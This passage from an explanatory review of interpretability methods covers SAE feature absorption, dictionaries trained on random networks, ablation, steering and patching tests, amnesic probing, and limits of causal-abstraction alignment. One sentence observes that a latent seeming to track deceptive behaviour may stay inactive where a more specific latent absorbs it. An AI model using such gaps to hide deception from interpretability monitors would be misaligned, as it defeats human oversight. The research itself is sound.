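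The same pattern appeared in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", but it was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Another latent was active on variants of "short". Its direction overlapped with a linear probe for S only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

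Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used the S component of the latent for "short" by setting that latent to zero while the model was naming the word's first letter. This changed the answer's score far more than removing any other latent did. When they first took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using "starts with S" even though the dictionary showed only "short".

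Absorption is therefore an example of a dictionary missing something the model uses. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the width or sparsity did not remove it. They point out that a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour could be inactive in exactly the cases where the dictionary has a more specific latent.

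### Dictionaries for random networks

If latents mostly describe the data, a dictionary should look reasonable even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models. They used sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

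| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | They used the model's original random weights, from before training |
| Randomised, including embeddings | They redrew all weights at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but they kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output |
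| Control | They kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise at every occurrence |

They used a language model to measure interpretability in two steps. The model first reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. It then receives texts with some tokens marked and judges from the description whether the latent is active on those tokens. A latent scores well if its description helps the model judge correctly.

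On the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained network and all three random ones overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. The gap in interpretability was wider for the smallest model, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Their dictionary for the random network contained many latents for single tokens, such as "span" or "nature", and others that they could not sensibly interpret.

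The control helps explain what the score measures. In a random network, "papers" has the same input vector each time it occurs. The residual stream carries that vector forward, so later activations can still contain a recognisable direction for "papers". The control gives "papers" a different vector each time, so later activations have no such direction.

Random layers preserve sparse structure more generally. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

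Wx = (WD)z

The directions are new, but the same few features are active, so a dictionary can still recover those features. This argument ignores the network's nonlinear functions. Heap and colleagues also passed word vectors through a small random network with ReLUs, and SAEs reconstructed the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. The network may therefore have added some apparent structure of its own. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

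Width makes single-token latents easy to learn, since the dictionary for the largest model had 262,144 latents and Pythia has only about 50,000 tokens. But width isn't the whole explanation, because a dictionary doesn't have to cover every token for its latents to be easy to describe. On a model with a billion parameters, a dictionary only twice as wide as the activations, with four latents active at a time, scored about as well on interpretability, though it reconstructed the activations much worse.

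Heap and colleagues had expected trained networks to give more abstract latents, so they looked for a measure of this. Theirs is the *entropy* of a latent's activity across different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activity in its strongest examples. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

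In trained networks, entropy rose from early to late layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed low. Entropy alone is a poor measure of abstractness, because it was highest in the control, whose latents respond to many tokens for no describable reason. Combining it with the interpretability score works better, because only the trained network had latents that were active on many different tokens and also easy to describe.

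A latent for "papers" corresponds to something in the activations of both random and trained networks, so Heap and colleagues' results don't make a trained network's latents spurious. But a high average score isn't evidence that the dictionary has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion. They also mention a different result from chess, where Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure about games from trained transformers than from random ones. The useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to single tokens, so the network has to compute them.

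Single-token latents are common in dictionaries for trained models too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2024) reports that many latents in a widely used set of SAEs mostly follow simple statistics of the input. It adds a fixed vector for each token to the reconstruction, so the latents only have to account for what the token alone doesn't predict. It reports that the resulting latents are more interesting.

### Partly random dictionaries

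One can also randomise the dictionary instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with a known right answer, then used randomised dictionaries on real activations.

Each artificial activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, each with a random direction. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, and the average number active matched the average number of features in an activation. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with it. In the more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, the SAEs' reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations (their *explained variance*). Three of the four types of SAE, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka,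 recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

These figures are less contradictory than they look because, at the feature frequencies used in this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data by finding those features and approximating the rest with directions that match no particular feature.

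Rarity isn't the only cause. When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of them, with an explained variance of about 67%, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The task was hard, since the rule of thumb k log(m/k) suggests that iterative sparse recovery would need about 100 dimensions, and there were only 100. But TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable. An SAE can thus reconstruct activations reasonably well without finding the right directions. TopK also did best on a second artificial test with correlated features, but it had no such advantage over random baselines on a real language model.

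For that comparison, Korznikov and colleagues mostly used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents. They built three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, but training may change them as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
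- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights, so that chance largely decides which inputs activate a latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder's directions.

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. *Sparse probing* selects the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, from other examples, and measures how well that latent alone predicts the concept. *Causal editing* replaces some latents for one word with those for another, for example to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The baselines' headline scores were 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72, and 0.72 for the trained SAEs.

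These scores don't all come from the same baseline. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs are more mixed:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

It is too strong to say that the frozen and soft-frozen decoders match the fully trained version overall. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but is poor at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing but is poor at probing. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, although each test had only three runs per dictionary.

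The editing score should also be compared with about 0.5 rather than 0. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely better than 0.5. On the other two layers tested, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. A baseline that matches the trained SAEs there shows little, because they barely improved on doing nothing.

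This leaves the soft-frozen decoder as the main evidence on editing, and it isn't very random. If a direction of length 1 keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, the part at right angles to the start can have a length of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

and training can choose that part freely. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a great deal of room. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature. This is true, but it could still come within 0.6. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves a learned part of at most 0.31. Editing fell only to 0.681, and probing from 0.659 to 0.637. That result is harder to explain by what the directions learned.

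Interpretability depends on when a latent is active, and the first two baselines still learn when each latent should activate. With the frozen encoder, latents activate mostly at random, and only about 30% of them scored above 0.7. Learning the encoder therefore seems to matter a good deal for interpretability, even if learning the directions does not.

Width probably explains much of the baselines' success at probing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, the test is likely to find one that happens to correlate with a concept like "written in French". Korznikov and colleagues conclude that scale alone can inflate these scores. The same concern applies to some of the evidence for wide dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that their measures of quality generally improved with width, but one of those measures used the best single latent for each of 61 tasks, and a wider dictionary provides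 more candidates. Causal editing is even more flexible, because it trains a mask to choose which latents to swap. Many random directions together may carry a fact about Paris even if no single one represents it.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the results support that restraint. When a partly random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score can't show whether the trained dictionary has found the model's features. As with control tasks for probes, the useful quantity is the difference from the baseline, and the trained dictionaries consistently explained more variance than the partly random ones.

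### Do two dictionaries find the same features?

Another check is to train a second dictionary for the same layer. If the latents correspond to definite parts of the model, both dictionaries should contain them. Some agreement occurs by chance, because each latent is compared with its closest match in the other dictionary. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match has a cosine similarity of about 0.1. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares each similarity score with the score for random dictionaries. For SAEs trained with little compute, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random level.

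More training helps, even after the standard scores have nearly levelled off. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations. Reconstruction and sparse probing scores were already close to their final level at 5 million. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents at 5 million had a close match in the dictionary trained on all 500 million. At 50 million, 29% did.

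Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose had earlier found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction. They also found that these latents cluster in small groups of dimensions that recur from one dictionary to the next, so the latents need not be noise. The dictionaries pick out the same part of the space as important but divide it differently, much as one dictionary might describe a red square with two latents and another with one.

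## Does changing the activations show that a feature is used?

Two dictionaries can divide a layer's activations differently and both reconstruct them well, so reconstruction can't show which latents the network uses. A more direct test is to change the activations during a run, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the new output with the original.

### Removing, steering and patching

Suppose a tool reports a feature along a direction v of length 1. The amount of the feature in an activation h is then the weighted sum v·h. Researchers change this amount in three ways:

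| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Removal, or ablation | h − (v·h)v |
| Steering by a chosen amount α | h + αv |
| Patching from another input with activation s | h + (v·s − v·h)v |

In the network that outputs 2a + b, let v be the direction for the bit a. On the input (1, 1), removing v from the activations lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the output depended on something along v. This doesn't show that the tool named the feature correctly, because the output would fall by the same amount if the name were wrong. On the input (0, 1), removing v changes nothing, although the network uses a there too.

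Removal can also have no effect because the network stores the property in a second place. Sometimes later components that are normally inactive take over when an earlier one fails, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction. Adding 5v to (1, 1) raises the output to 13, which no pair of bits could produce. This may be enough for someone who wants to control the network, but it isn't evidence that ordinary activations ever vary along v.

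Patching inserts a value that the network computed on another input, and the researcher can predict the exact result. If v stands for a, patching v from (0, 0) into (1, 1) must give the output for (0, 1), which is 1. Of the three interventions, patching comes closest to testing whether the network uses the property as the researcher defined it.

### Properties that could not help

Networks often encode properties that are useless for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks classify the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs from the full data. They repeated the experiment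 with singular subjects and with singular objects.

In a network that averages its activations over the sentence, probes predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy after the restricted training and 82.9% after the ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. The accuracies were 78.8% and 79.5% for the number of the subject, and 75.5% and 76.1% for the number of the object. Memorising words can't explain these results, because the words that carried the property in the probes' training data did not recur in their test data.

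Much of the information came from the word vectors, which Ravichander and colleagues had taken from a model trained on other text. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, and the restriction again made almost no difference. In an artificial test, the networks only had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, but probes could still tell, well above chance, whether a string contained a "c" that the researchers had inserted at random.

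A property that could not help during training may still influence the output, for instance because it was already present in the word vectors. Ravichander and colleagues did not change any activations here, so they showed that probes recover useless properties, which is a slightly weaker result than showing that probes recover unused ones.

### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from an English version of BERT and measured the damage to its word predictions. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probe did hardly better than always giving the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

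BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal. The table gives percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right without the property | Words right without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
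| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could decode the starts and ends of phrases well, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was −0.09. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, especially since the number of directions removed varied so much.

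These removals also came after BERT's last transformer layer, so they could affect only the output step. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, predictions worsened most for layers 5 to 7, though not by much for phrase starts. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in the middle of the network but not at the end.

The kind of damage can be more informative than the amount. With the target word hidden, removing information about 12 parts of speech from BERT's activations cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Random removal left accuracy at 73% and 39%. After the part-of-speech removal, BERT proposed "rotate" for "and" and "say" for "of". We would expect a model that has lost information about grammatical categories to confuse them.

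The removal method was much too blunt for some properties, however. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves very little of anything. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared it with two more precise methods. *Mean projection* removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. *LEACE* removes all linear information about the labels while changing the activations as little as possible. Each cell gives the percentage of words right after removing the property, then after removing random directions:

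| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the test could not show that BERT used them. The newer methods passed this control every time. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 87 points in the first study but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so most of the original damage must have come from losing other information.

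All three methods remove only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may restore it. After Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. In such a case, an unchanged output would not show that BERT doesn't use the property.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Patching changes a single value instead of hundreds of directions, but researchers have to choose the direction, and they often use a computer search to find one that has the desired effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can succeed even in a part of the network that doesn't process the property being studied.

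Their smallest example turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is always zero. Here are the results of patching from an input of 3, with the activation (3, 0, 3), into an input of 1:

| Direction patched | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
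| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The last row uses the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1 as (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations have values of 3/√2 and 1/√2 along it. Adding the difference, 2/√2, along this direction adds 1 to each of the first two coordinates. The first coordinate distinguishes the two inputs, and the second affects the output, but neither does both. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores x along (1, 1, 0).

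Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, the right next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The feed-forward layer in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues still searched it, as well as the residual stream after layer 8, for a direction that encodes the order of the names.

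The table shows how far each patch moved GPT-2 towards the wrong name. At 100%, GPT-2 has no preference on average between the two names.

| What they patched | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
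| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feed-forward direction got most of its effect from a part that can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect when tested the same way. The feed-forward layer turns 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

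### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, pointing out that the three-number network can also be described as computing x − x + x. Let p be the sum of the first two coordinates and q the first minus the second. Both equal x on ordinary inputs, and the output is p − q plus the third coordinate. Patching along (1, 1, 0) changes only p, from 1 to 3, so the output becomes 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. On this view, the patch separates two real pathways that normally cancel.

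Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but find it implausible for GPT-2. Such directions should exist in nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components, whatever its weights. It would be surprising if all of them contained strong pathways that cancelled almost exactly. This seems the better argument, and the result with random weights supports it, since those weights contained no learned information about names.

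Wu and colleagues also argue that the test itself is flawed. They apply it to the third coordinate, which everyone agrees carries x to the output. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector produces only 20% of the original effect, so the third coordinate fails the test.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, changes the output all the way to 3. But (1, 1, 0) then passes too, so the test still doesn't work in the small network. The output depends on only one direction, so removing the components that don't affect the output turns every candidate into that same direction. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

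The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They note that a shift of 50% can be trivial, such as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to an answer, so three components with shifts of this size would be enough to change it. Wu and colleagues changed about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the feed-forward layer, so both groups agree that the useful direction is in the residual stream.

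Makelov and colleagues also changed which facts GPT-2 XL gave, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair can just produce the answer it was fitted to produce. Geiger later became a co-author of the published version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which adds that the illusion seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

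### Activations that never occur naturally

Ordinary activations in the three-number network have the form (x, 0, x), so (2, 1, 1) can't occur without an intervention. But (1, 0, 3), the result of patching the third coordinate, can't either. An intervention can therefore produce activations that can't otherwise occur and still give the right answer.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that interventions commonly produce activations unlike the model's ordinary ones. They examined three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and patching along learned directions. In all three, the changed activations were further from the ordinary ones than ordinary activations were from each other. The paper also mentions experiments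 that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

The change is harmless if later weights ignore it, like the mismatched first coordinate in (1, 0, 3). It is harmful when it activates something that normally plays no part. In one of their examples, activations have four entries, and the next layer has three neurons:

- ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if any of them is active. Ordinary activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and for B they are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron is inactive in all four.

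To steer from B to A, the researcher adds the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third neuron. The network then outputs "A", but through a neuron that plays no part in recognising A. With the second B activation, the same vector works through the first neuron, which ordinary A activations also use. The success rate is 100%, so the researcher would have to look at the neurons' activity to see the difference.

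The remedy Grant and colleagues propose is to train the patching direction so that changed activations stay near ordinary ones. For each patch, they take ordinary activations that already have the intended values and average them into a target t. If h′ is the patched activation, they add this penalty to the training loss:

½‖h′ − t‖² − ½cos(h′, t)

The penalty is lowest when the patched activation equals the target. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought patched activations closer to ordinary ones without making the patches less successful. On artificial data, training on a modified penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

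A direction that keeps patched activations close to ordinary ones can still include parts the network doesn't use. In the three-number network, the target for an input of 3 is (3, 0, 3). Patching along (1, 0, 1) reaches it exactly, so the penalty favours this direction over the third coordinate alone. The penalty rules out the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), but the direction it favours includes the first coordinate, which has no effect. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

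### Predicting an effect from the weights

A researcher can also use the network's weights to predict what a feature does, and then test the prediction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) did this for SAE latents in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Putting a latent's dictionary direction through the model's output layer, as the logit lens does with activations, gives a score for every token without requiring any texts. The scores predict which words the latent promotes. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

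Liu and Deng classed a latent as *semantic* if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's word vectors, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models met all three conditions. The rest may serve other functions, so Liu and Deng also used the weights to predict which latents influence attention in the next layer.

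They tested the predictions by removing latents on the texts where those latents were most active. For each semantic latent, they also removed a comparison latent of matched size that was active at the same position but had no coherent set of tokens. Removing the semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median effect on the predicted token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison latents. A change of 0.8 in the score changes the odds of one token against another by a factor of about 2.2. Removing the latents that the weights linked to attention also changed attention far more than removing their comparison latents did.

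This is better evidence than a description based only on the texts that activate a latent, because the prediction could have failed. However, Liu and Deng report only the size of the change in the token's score, while the weights also predict its sign. For example, removing a latent that promotes "freezer" should make "freezer" less likely. In the attention test, they matched latents by the length of their directions, but a latent may still be far more active than its partner on the text that activates it most, so removing it can change the activation more.

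Evidence from the weights is also limited. Subtracting any direction that points towards the output vector for "freezer" will tend to lower that token's score, however the direction was chosen. The result confirms what the model does with this direction, but the model might still treat it as a mixture of several features, as it might treat "red square" as a colour and a shape.

### Checks that make an intervention informative

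Changing activations along a random direction shows how much any change of the same size would affect the output. Size should mean how far the activation moves, which can differ even when the number of directions is the same. On average, 41 random directions out of 768 contain about 5% of the variation in BERT's activations. Mean projection removes 41 directions chosen because activations differ along them, so they may contain much more. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' random control therefore probably changed the activations too little. A single random direction is also too weak a comparison for a direction that a researcher has searched for. Running the same search on a layer with random weights is a stricter test, and it revealed the problem in GPT-2.

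Testing on new inputs guards against directions that fit only a few examples, such as those for single pairs of facts, but it is not enough by itself. Makelov and colleagues still obtained the 46.7% shift on names, objects and sentence templates that the search had not used. Inputs from a different context can reveal more. In an extension of Grant and colleagues' example, steering towards A gives the right answer in some contexts but a third answer, C, in others where C would never normally occur.

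The most demanding check is to write down, before the intervention, which output should change, in which direction and by how much, and which outputs should stay the same. In the network that outputs 2a + b, a researcher can make such a prediction for the bit a but not for whether a and b differ. The researcher should also choose the measure in advance, because the same patch in GPT-2 looks like a substantial effect on one measure (46.7%) and a failure on another (4.2%).

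## Can a flexible enough mapping make any network implement any algorithm?

An algorithm specifies how the output should change if any of its intermediate results changes. One seemingly reasonable test of whether a network implements the algorithm is to change the matching parts of the network's activations and check that the output always changes as predicted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that almost any network passes this test for any algorithm that solves the network's task, if there are no limits on what counts as a matching part.

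### Matching a network to an algorithm

In the *hierarchical equality* task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for it computes two variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and then checks whether they have the same value. Given two circles followed by a star and a moon, the first variable is true and the second is false, so the answer is "no". Changing only the first variable to false makes the answer "yes".

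For an algorithm to be a *causal abstraction* of a network, there must be a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Under this translation, changing an activation and running the rest of the network must give the same result as changing the corresponding variable and running the rest of the algorithm. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) are both zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they correspond to the variable "the first pair matches".

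Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others developed, therefore rewrites the activations with an *alignment map* φ, an invertible function whose output has as many coordinates as the activation. It works like this:

1. The researcher picks a layer and decides which of the rewritten coordinates will stand for each variable.
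2. The network processes two inputs, a base and a source, and φ rewrites both activations.
3. The researcher copies one variable's coordinates from the source to the base.
4. The inverse map φ⁻¹ turns the mixture back into an activation, and the network's remaining layers compute an output from it.
5. The algorithm undergoes the same swap, and its output serves as the correct answer. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network's output match this answer, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

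*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps on pairs held out from training for which the two outputs match. Guessing gives about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task.

In the original method, φ is a rotation. If a variable has just one coordinate, the swap is the same as patching along one direction, and the method can fail in the same way, by finding a direction that works through a normally inactive part of the network. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation or even linear.

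### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with all texts or all digital images of a given size.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activation.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation from which the network clearly prefers that answer.
- The network is large enough. It has a coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
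- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for every algorithm that solves the task, there is a set of alignment maps, one per layer, with which every swap changes the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100%.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second. Among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network, they found no two with the same activation. The third can fail in theory for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it mostly holds in practice.

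### The proof on four inputs

The network that outputs 2a + b never computes whether its two bits differ, but an algorithm that does can still give the right answer for all four inputs. It computes d = a XOR b, works out a from d and b, and then outputs 2a + b. Because b stays fixed when d changes, changing d always has a definite effect.

To align the network with this algorithm, the proof first gives every activation an arbitrary label and writes that label in *every* coordinate:

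(0, 0) → (1, 1), (0, 1) → (2, 2), (1, 0) → (3, 3), (1, 1) → (4, 4)

The first coordinate stands for d. It holds a label that a lookup table can convert to d: 1 and 4 mean d = 0, while 2 and 3 mean d = 1. The second coordinate is the spare one. It still identifies the base input after a swap, and therefore b.

Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate gives (2, 1), a combination that no input produces. It means d = 1 and b = 0, for which the algorithm outputs 2. Since no input produces (2, 1), φ⁻¹ may send it to any unused activation from which the network outputs 2. One choice is (0.5, 1), because 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, and there are infinitely many others. The table shows the output that each swap needs:

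| Base | d from (0, 0) | d from (0, 1) | d from (1, 0) | d from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

On the diagonal, an input swaps with itself, so the network gives its ordinary, correct output. For the other 12 cells, φ⁻¹ picks an activation that gives the required output. The same method works for the table of any other algorithm that solves the task. The general proof repeats this method layer by layer. It never runs out of activations because uncountably many lead to each answer, while swaps produce only countably many combinations.

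In this construction, φ performs all the computation that involves d. Whoever builds the map works out the algorithm's answer and then chooses an activation that makes the network output it, so the network contributes only its last step.

The map in the proof can send neighbouring activations to unrelated places, which might suggest ruling out maps that look unnatural. For these four inputs, however, a much simpler map also works:

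(a, b) → (a XOR b, b)

Swapping its first coordinate always produces one of the four ordinary activations, and the output matches the algorithm's prediction. Checking whether the patched activations look normal would therefore find nothing wrong, although the network never computes XOR.

### What training can find

The theorem says only that a suitable map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, where each object was a vector of four random numbers. It was over 99% accurate. They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves activations unchanged, so each variable needs its own neurons. The linear map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The nonlinear map is a *reversible network*, which splits a vector into two parts, u and v, and repeats steps such as

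(u, v) → (u + F(v), v)

where F is a small neural network. Subtracting F(v) undoes the step, so the map stays invertible however complicated F is.

For the algorithm with two equality variables, the identity map generally did worst. Linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, which would normally suggest that the network has already combined the two variables by then. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, including the third. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs.

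Training failed for another algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects. IIA for this algorithm stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The reversible network did not exceed 55% even on its 1.28 million training examples, but when trained on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on them. It apparently had enough capacity to memorise a small set of swaps but not to represent the map that exists according to the theorem. This map is also hard to learn because the trained network gives very similar activations to inputs that agree on both equality variables.

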